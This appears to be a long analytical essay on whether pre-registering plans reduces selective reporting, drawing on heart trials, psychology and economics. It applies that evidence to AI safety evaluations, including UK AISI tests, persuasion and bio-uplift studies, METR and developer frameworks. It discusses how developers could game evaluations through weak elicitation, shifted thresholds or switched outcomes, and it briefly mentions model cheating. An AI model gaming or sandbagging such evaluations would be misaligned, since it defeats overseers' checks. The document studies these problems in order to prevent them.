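Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing, but none of the earlier ones.

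Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the trial researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, about half the trials could have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate. This is the study's best evidence that committing to one primary outcome matters.

Kaplan and Irvin's study is weaker evidence about public registration. In their table, 18 of the 25 "pre-registered" trials started before 2000, and ClinicalTrials.gov did not open until February of that year. Most of these researchers therefore can't have registered there before their trials began. They may have fixed the primary outcome in an internal protocol, or the institute's closer supervision of later trials may have kept them to it. Ordinary heart care also improved over the period, which makes it harder for a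 new treatment to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't establish that registration caused the change.

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology, which journals accept before any results exist, with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some registered reports repeat earlier studies that researchers already doubt, but excluding direct replications raised the figure for registered reports only to 50%.

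A success rate of 96% is hard to believe in any field where researchers test uncertain ideas, so ordinary papers probably leave out many failures. But some of the gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. The gap was smaller in comparisons that also counted ordinary pre-registration. *Preregistration in practice* cites one by Schäfer and Schwarz, in which 64% of pre-registered results were positive against 79% of the others, and another by Toth and colleagues, in which the figures were 48% and 66%.

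Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, report that parapsychologists used an early form of registered report long before mainstream psychologists did, and that those reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles. Fewer positive results could mean that researchers are making fewer false claims or that they are missing real effects. Most scientists doubt that psychic effects exist, so in this field the first explanation is more likely.

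Economists have come closest to separating the effect of registering a study from the effect of writing a detailed plan, because their main registry requires only brief information and makes the analysis plan optional. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials in advance, 44 of them with an analysis plan.

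One of their methods compares the number of results in equally narrow bands just above and just below the conventional cut-off for statistical significance. If researchers report everything they find, the two numbers should be about the same. An excess just above the cut-off suggests that researchers have adjusted their analyses to reach significance or left out results that didn't reach it. Registration alone made no detectable difference to this pattern. Among registered trials, though, the share of these borderline results that were significant was about ten percentage points lower when the researchers had filed an analysis plan.

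Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to reach publication than a non-significant one:

| Trials | How many times as likely |
|---|---|
| Not registered in advance | 1.67 |
| Registered without an analysis plan | 2.09 |
| Registered with an analysis plan | 1.38 |

Brodeur and colleagues had not planned the comparison behind the finding about analysis plans, and they call it exploratory. The borderline pattern appeared at the usual 5% level of significance but not at 10%, and trials with a plan were not clearly better on this measure than unregistered trials. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as pre-registered if its researchers registered it before it ended, so some researchers may have seen data before registering. The figures come from a working paper, but Brodeur and colleagues kept the same two conclusions in the version that *Journal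 of Political Economy Microeconomics* published later in 2024.

None of these studies can support a firm causal claim, because nobody assigned the researchers to register or not. Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods that differed in many ways, while the psychologists and economists compared researchers who had made different choices. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for differences between authors and journals, but careful researchers may be both more likely to write a plan and less likely to manipulate results.

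Random assignment would solve this problem. In the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, journals are running randomised trials of a related policy on how authors revise their papers. A regulator could, for example, draw lots to decide which of a developer's evaluations need a registered plan in the first year.

### What the evidence implies for model tests

If the economists' results also hold for model evaluations, a bare registry entry does little beyond showing that a test exists. About a third of the estimates that Brodeur and colleagues examined in registered trials concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention.

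Naming one primary outcome seems to matter more. The heart trials had many favourable secondary results, but the researchers couldn't present them as the main result. In the hacking test, naming "tasks solved in the highest-scoring of the four runs" as the primary outcome constrains the developer in the same way, because switching to a more convenient measure would leave a visible mismatch between the plan and the report.

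Registered reports show the largest gap, but they combine several safeguards, and nobody has separated their effects. Reviewers read the plan early, the journal promises to publish, and someone outside the research team can enforce the plan. According to the Center for Open Science, a journal can't withdraw its acceptance because of the results, but it can if the researchers fail to follow the registered protocol. A developer that publishes its own model report has no outside editor to enforce its plan.

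Someone therefore has to be given the job of comparing the report with the plan, because interested readers can't be relied on to do it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told Goldacre and colleagues that any interested reader could make the comparison, but it took them between one and seven hours per trial. If a model report covered 14 registered tests and each took as long to check as a trial, the full check would take between 14 and 98 hours, and few customers or journalists would do that. PREP-Eval ends with a final report on deviations, but the evaluation team writes that report about its own work.

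A custodian or regulator could reduce the work by checking a random sample. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats recently published studies, picks papers at random from leading journals. Its ratings include how well the researchers followed their registrations. If a developer didn't know which of its 14 tests would be checked, it would have to be careful with all of them. The checker also needs its own place to publish. Goldacre and colleagues put every assessment and letter on their own website, which mattered because the journals rejected most of the letters.

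Effective registration should lead to fewer positive results in drug trials, but AI developers hope for low scores, so it should lead them to report more high scores and hold back more models.

Researchers could also eventually look for a pattern like the one in economics. If the threshold is 40 and many models score 38 or 39 while hardly any score 40 or 41, someone should look closely at how the developers got those scores. The pattern wouldn't prove manipulation, because a developer might honestly keep adding safety training until the model passed. Seeing it would also take many comparable registered tests, so for now researchers can only check reports one at a time.

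### Registering a bad test

Registration can also make a poor test look better than it is. Suppose the developer registers the 100 hacking tasks with a limit of 20 minutes per task and no tools. The model solves three, and the developer announces that a pre-registered evaluation found no dangerous hacking ability. Because the report follows the plan, a reader who ran all six checks would find nothing wrong.

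This is a serious objection, because people seem to read too much into registration. Brodeur and colleagues believe that economists give registered studies extra credit even when the registration barely constrains the researchers, though their evidence of what readers think is only anecdotal. *Psychological Science* printed its badge on papers whose plans nobody had reviewed, and readers who saw it would reasonably have assumed that the authors had followed the plan. A developer could exploit the same trust to present weak elicitation as rigorous.

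The usual reply is that the test would be just as weak without registration, and the public entry at least exposes the weakness. Anyone can see the 20-minute limit in March, before the developer has a score to defend. A critic who objects then can't be accused of merely disliking the result, and can cite the objection later if the developer keeps the limit.

That reply is right about the practice, but it works only if a competent person reads the entry in time. Somebody should therefore review the elicitation before the counted runs begin, as journals do with registered reports. The evidence for such review is encouraging but limited. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*, Tim Errington, a lead author on the underlying study, suggests that the format may improve research quality, but adds that the study was observational,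 so causal inference is less certain than in a randomised trial. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of studies from psychology, also calls the evidence limited.

Compulsory registration could make the problem worse. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link between analysis plans and credible results might disappear if everyone had to file a plan. Researchers who write a plan voluntarily probably care about it, whereas a developer that is required to file one could reuse last year's text and change only the model's name.

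A developer shouldn't describe a result just as "pre-registered", because the word refers only to when the developer fixed the plan. The report on the badly designed test could instead include a note such as "We registered the plan on 1 March 2027, before the first counted run, and did not amend it. The model had 20 minutes per task and no tools. Nobody outside the company reviewed the elicitation."

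## Which evaluators and developers have done it

The best public examples of registered plans come from studies of how people use frontier models or respond to them. None was used to decide whether a developer could release a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the clearest description of pre-registration for pre-release tests, but it approves its plans internally.

Five questions apply to every case: what the team fixed, when it did so, who held the plan, whether an outsider can check it, and whether the report followed it.

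### The UK institute's model tests

PREP-Eval (Carro et al.) cites UK AISI as an organisation that already pre-registers. UK AISI described the practice in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account of its first year of testing. Under the International Network's 2026 definition, staff approve the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up a new model. This definition repeats UK AISI's description almost word for word, so it probably came from the institute.

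The plan has four parts:

- **Background:** the risk the test addresses and how the harm might come about.
- **Method:** the tasks, the baselines for comparison, the scoring, and how staff will analyse and present the results.
- **Elicitation:** guidelines for adjusting prompts, tools and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).
- **Expected results:** the claims and headline statements the team expects to make.

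The plan leaves out the final prompts and settings because staff choose them after they get access to the model. This is sensible, but UK AISI does not say whether its guidelines also set a budget or a stopping rule.

UK AISI wants its staff to know what the report will look like, to have less to do while the model is available, and to leave time for its research directors and external advisers to comment. All three improve work done under time pressure, but none requires an outside custodian. The institute does not mention preventing selective reporting as an aim.

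The 2024 plans also don't seem to have included thresholds. The institute said it aimed to define in advance which results would count as crossing one. Its pilot approach had three tiers of testing, and "concerning or surprising findings" in a quick automated test would lead to a slower, more thorough one. Without a number, staff have to decide whether a score is surprising after they have seen it. A registered rule could instead require the slower test whenever a model beats the previous best score by ten points.

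UK AISI links to no registered plan in its account. It may have shared plans in confidence, and its external advisers see some of the work, but the public can't compare a plan with the report that followed. The institute could fix much of this with little extra work by publishing the title, approval date and hash of the document it already writes and approves before each test.

### The same institute's persuasion experiments

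The institute's researchers have been much more open when studying people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AISI supported the study and employs several of the researchers.

In the first three experiments, people rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

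The team registered every experiment on OSF before collecting data, along with a tournament it used to find persuasive members of the public. It specified in advance the statistical formula, some of the rules for excluding participants and, for the donation experiment, the one persuasion strategy the AI would use. It lists its deviations in an appendix and has published its data and code, so an outsider can check most of the work.

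One registered rule, on sample size, was loose. The team planned to recruit the largest samples its budget and timetable allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations with each type of human persuader. Such a rule could let researchers stop as soon as the results look good, but the final numbers ranged from 975 to 1,108, so there is little sign that anyone did this.

The donation result shows why a reader should look up which comparison a team registered. Hackenburg and colleagues had planned to compare how much people gave after talking to AI and after talking to a fundraiser. The difference was 14.7% of the bonus, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1. In their abstract, they instead say that AI was more than three times as effective. They appear to have divided AI's effect, 21.3 points above a control group, by the fundraisers' 6.6. Both figures describe the data honestly, but the ratio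 is much less certain than the planned difference because the fundraisers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the policy experiments, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The team states that it had not registered this follow-up, so readers can give it less weight than the main results.

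The institute's policy prevents the team from sharing most of the transcripts, partly because they often contain personal data and somebody could use them to train a more persuasive model. The team could still publish its plans, data and 24 example conversations. AISI could probably do the same with its model tests, keeping dangerous tasks private and publishing the rest.

These experiments had no threshold for required action, so no company would have had to change its model even if AI had beaten the debaters by 20 points.

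### A registered trial with laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five harmless tasks. Seventy-six could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

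The team registered the trial on AsPredicted before the participants started, naming one primary outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). It registered a detailed analysis plan separately, after the trial began but before the investigators learned who had been in which group. Hong and colleagues give both registration numbers and link to an appendix and the analysis plan on the trial team's website. A careful reader would check those copies against the versions on AsPredicted.

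The trial produced several results that somebody could have made the headline:

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Primary outcome |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | Secondary outcome, P = 0.059 |
| Completed the cell task, among people who stayed for nearly the whole trial | 79.7% | 62.5% | Supporting analysis, P = 0.025 |
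| Success on a "typical" task | About 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74–2.62) | Comparison group | Analysis devised afterwards |

An AI company seeking reassurance would cite the top row, while someone who wanted to raise the alarm would cite the third, the only statistically significant comparison in the table. Because the team had named its primary outcome in advance, readers know that the top row is the result the trial was designed to measure. They can also see that the team hadn't chosen its one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI, to suit the data. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value from 0.025 to 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance.

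The primary outcome may not be the most informative one, though. When planning the trial, the team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the primary outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, so the result is compatible with AI seriously hindering or substantially helping participants.

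Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks afterwards and estimated the 1.4-fold improvement. They label this analysis post hoc, and its interval is consistent with no effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, likewise reports no significant advantage before describing a positive trend. A developer shouldn't cite the pooled estimate as proof of danger or the primary outcome as proof of safety. The pooled estimate is a good reason to run a larger trial, particularly since the models date from mid-2025.

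### How the laboratory trial handled changes

The team disclosed several changes to its registered plan. It replaced the registered statistical test, which works poorly when very few people succeed, with one designed for small numbers. On the second day, it added an easier standard for the introductory task because so few people had met the original one. After the trial ended but before unblinding, it cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. It explained that participants had received too little material to meet the old standard, and it based the new one on what its own staff could achieve.

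The investigators moved the threshold after the work was finished, but they didn't know which results belonged to which group, so they couldn't have chosen a standard that favoured AI or the internet. The change could still raise the success rate in both groups.

Blinding can't protect a test of a single model in this way because there is no second group. In the invented hacking test, anyone who sees the total sees the answer. Blinding would also be little help to a developer that had promised to act if, say, 10% of novices succeeded with its model. The developer could move the overall rate across that line by changing what counted as success, without knowing who was in which group. It should have an outsider approve any late change to the definition of success.

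The trial also has a good method for assigning people to groups. An independent statistician made the assignments using random numbers from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a US government service that publishes new ones at regular intervals. This applies the same idea as the lottery-number trick for selecting tasks. The team had registered in advance the times of the numbers it would use, so anyone can look them up and rerun the program.

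Forecasters also made commitments. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Active Site wanted them to predict the results and to register how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. A forecaster who had said beforehand that a null result would halve their estimate would find it awkward to dismiss that result later. Developers could also register how results would change their estimates before a test, even if they aren't ready to commit to an action.

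### What a primary outcome can't settle

Even with registration, the team had to decide what to measure. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the trial recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The team tested whether that knowledge would help beginners at a laboratory bench and found no clear advantage on the trial's main measure.

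*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), dated eight days after Hong's paper, reported the opposite for work done on a computer. Novices with language models did significantly better than those with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. The two findings are compatible, because knowing what to do is different from doing it by hand. But a developer that chose between these measures after seeing both results could claim either large assistance or almost none. A developer should therefore justify its measure in the protocol by explaining which step is hardest for a real attacker.

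### Independent evaluators and academics

METR has published much of its method in general form. In 2024 it posted an example protocol for testing how well a model acts on its own, and guidelines for elicitation. It also had a standing rule for scoring cheating before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. These show how METR usually works, but not which tasks and settings it had chosen for a particular model by a given date.

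One web search and one preprint search found no protocol that METR had registered for a particular model. This is weak evidence that none exists, and neither search would find a confidential plan. Apollo Research, SecureBio and RAND would each need a separate check, since their practices may differ from METR's. Epoch AI did not publish the rules for its Erdős benchmark until it released the first results.

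METR's trials with software developers fix part of the design in advance, one task at a time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), each task was defined before the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on it. This prevents anyone from choosing an easier task after learning that AI is available. The researchers also collected forecasts to compare with the results.

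This method couldn't solve a problem in a follow-up trial. Some developers and tasks never entered the experiment, and these may be the ones AI speeds up most (METR, 2026). METR is therefore changing the design, and it has publicly announced the change and its reasons, which is much of what a good amendment needs. A registry would also keep a copy of the old and new plans that METR couldn't alter.

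Academics have gone further with formal registration. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) mainly tests whether models score worse on safety when software breaks their work into steps than when they answer directly. It covers six leading models and four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored evaluations. Gringras, a Harvard researcher, registered the study on OSF and set a margin of two percentage points within which he would treat two conditions as equivalent.

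Two of the three software set-ups lowered the average score by 0.8 points each. With so much data, these differences were statistically significant, so without that margin he could have claimed that both set-ups make models less safe. The third set-up lowered the score by 7.3 points. It splits up the question and drops the multiple-choice options, so part of the model's work no longer concerns the same question.

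Gringras also had to change his plan after realising that the questions he had registered to test for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not test a safety property. He added a sycophancy benchmark in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control. He did not register a further experiment on question formats, but he froze its design before collecting data and labels it exploratory. Readers would still need to compare the addendum's date with the dates of the runs to confirm that the addendum came first.

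Gringras's results also support registering the scoring method. If he had used a simple keyword search instead of an AI judge to identify refusals, four of his five exploratory findings would have changed, and some would have reversed. But registration can't remove every source of bias. He built his software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. He discloses this, reports that his main finding holds without that model, and asks an independent team to repeat the work.

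He calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". This is one researcher's judgement, not a count, but other examples also come from researchers who don't make release decisions. Thomas and colleagues registered their next-model experiment publicly on AsPredicted, while Zhang locked the physics study's plans in a repository that Zhang controls. A proper count would need a record of which evaluations have a publicly verifiable plan. Reuel and colleagues include this question in their framework.

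### A developer's own test

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon and an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, tested whether models help non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. This test was more relevant to release than the academic studies were, because its results informed Amazon's decisions about safeguards and deployment.

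The researchers split the participants into three groups. The first wrote a plan using only public tools and later revised it with a model's help. The second used only public tools, and the third had a model from the start. This let them measure separately how much a model helps someone write a plan and improve an existing one. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

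The written criteria cover points that many frameworks leave vague. They set a minimum and maximum level of education for participants in most domains, limit the scenarios to attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and define "material" uplift as an improvement that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The experts sometimes rated a model's instructions as equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

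Gupta and colleagues recommend setting criteria in advance, but they name no registry when they describe the criteria, so outsiders have to trust Amazon about when it set them. The timing matters because nine measures, four domains and two kinds of uplift allow at least 72 comparisons. If these were independent and the models had no effect, three or four would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The measures overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but readers need to know that Amazon chose the rule for combining them before it had results.

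They also separate preliminary warning signs from confirmed findings. This is sensible if the developer has already said what confirmation requires. Otherwise, the developer could demand stronger evidence in whichever domain produced an unwelcome warning.

The study's main list of capability criteria runs C0, C1, C2 and C6, but the caption to a table of measures refers to C4. Renumbering may well explain this discrepancy. A dated, registered plan would show whether the study began with more criteria.

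Gupta and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, say that OpenAI's and Anthropic's assessments relied on expert judgement without control groups or statistical thresholds set in advance. Most of the authors work or worked for a competitor, and they describe past assessments, so their account can't establish what either company does now. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot protected the evaluator's prompts, but its published report described no threshold.

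### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Many developers have published thresholds, usually in a safety framework that applies to all their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

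The scores measure companies' written commitments. A company might follow a strict internal plan that isn't in its framework, or ignore a promise that earned it points. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that AI risk management is young compared with aviation safety. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies have room to improve by adopting what others already do.

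For pre-registration, the most important weakness is how companies define acceptable risk. All twelve scored below 25% on this, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company can publish such a threshold years before a test and still decide what it means after seeing the result.

Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection. In the hacking example, if a model solves 40 of the 100 tasks, a framework might require the company to show before release that its safeguards block 95% of harmful requests. That would be a clear commitment but not a registered test, because the framework wouldn't specify which checkpoint the company will test, how much effort it will put into elicitation, or whether the highest or lowest of four runs counts.

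A registered test supplies those details for one model, with a date. Some registered tests, such as the persuasion and laboratory studies, have no threshold, so they commit the researchers to a way of reporting results without committing anyone to act on them. A developer needs both a framework and a registered protocol, and the protocol should cite the exact version of the framework that applies.

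Some companies also judge risk relative to their competitors' models. A competitor's release could change the threshold while a test is under way. Stelling and colleagues warn that this practice could lower standards across the industry. If a developer uses a relative threshold, its protocol should at least name the competing model and the date of the comparison.

Some companies have weakened their commitments over time without clearly justifying the change. Without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has corrected a bad rule or relaxed an inconvenient one. Someone judging a release should save a copy of the framework before testing starts and compare it with the version in force at release. Few companies seem to have internal staff who would do this, since seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

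The law may give companies a reason to stay vague. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. It would be much easier to show that a company ignored "40 out of 100" than that it ignored "severe". Voluntary frameworks are therefore unlikely to become precise unless a rule also penalises vagueness.

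To check whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI registered a particular test, a reader can look for a registry identifier or a custodian's name in the model report, since a framework can't show this. If the report gives neither, the developer may still have lodged a plan in confidence with a government institute or an auditor. The reader can ask, but a registration that nobody outside can confirm shouldn't count in the developer's favor.

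| Case | What the team fixed | When | Who held the plan | Can an outsider check? | Did the report follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, model tests | Tasks, scoring, analysis, elicitation guidelines and a draft report | Before access to the model | The institute | No public plan linked from its account | The public can't tell |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Analysis, exclusions and, in one experiment, the AI's strategy | Before data collection | OSF | Yes, except for most transcripts | The team lists deviations and labels the unregistered follow-up |
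| Hong and colleagues | Primary outcome, then a detailed analysis plan | Before the start, then before unblinding | AsPredicted, with copies on the team's website | Yes, using the registration numbers and linked plans | The team discloses a new statistical test and a lower success standard |
| Gringras | Benchmarks, set-ups and margin of equivalence, with an addendum | Before the main study; readers should check the addendum's date | OSF | Yes | He explains the faulty questions and labels the unregistered part |
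| Thomas and colleagues | Procedure, data and a rule for eligible models | Before the eligible models came out | AsPredicted | Yes | The team discloses a difference in its pilot models |
| Zhang | Predictions, prompts and pass criteria | Before each counted round, by Zhang's account | Zhang's own repository | Partly; no outside timestamp in the paper | Zhang reports changing prompts between rounds |
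| METR, model tests | General protocols and a standing rule for cheating | Before individual tests | METR | Only the general method | METR gave its default score for GPT-5.6 Sol beside the alternatives |
| Epoch AI, Erdős benchmark | Budget, number of attempts and scoring | Published with the first results | Epoch AI | Only for models tested later | Epoch AI disclosed a correction to the costs |
| Gupta and colleagues, Amazon | Participants, scenarios and criteria for uplift | Before the study, by their account | No registry named with the criteria | Not the date | Outsiders need the earlier version to tell |
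| Developers' frameworks, as scored by Stelling and colleagues | Thresholds for many models, often in words | Before a given test, but companies revise them | Each company | The wording, but often not the score that would meet it | Often impossible to determine |
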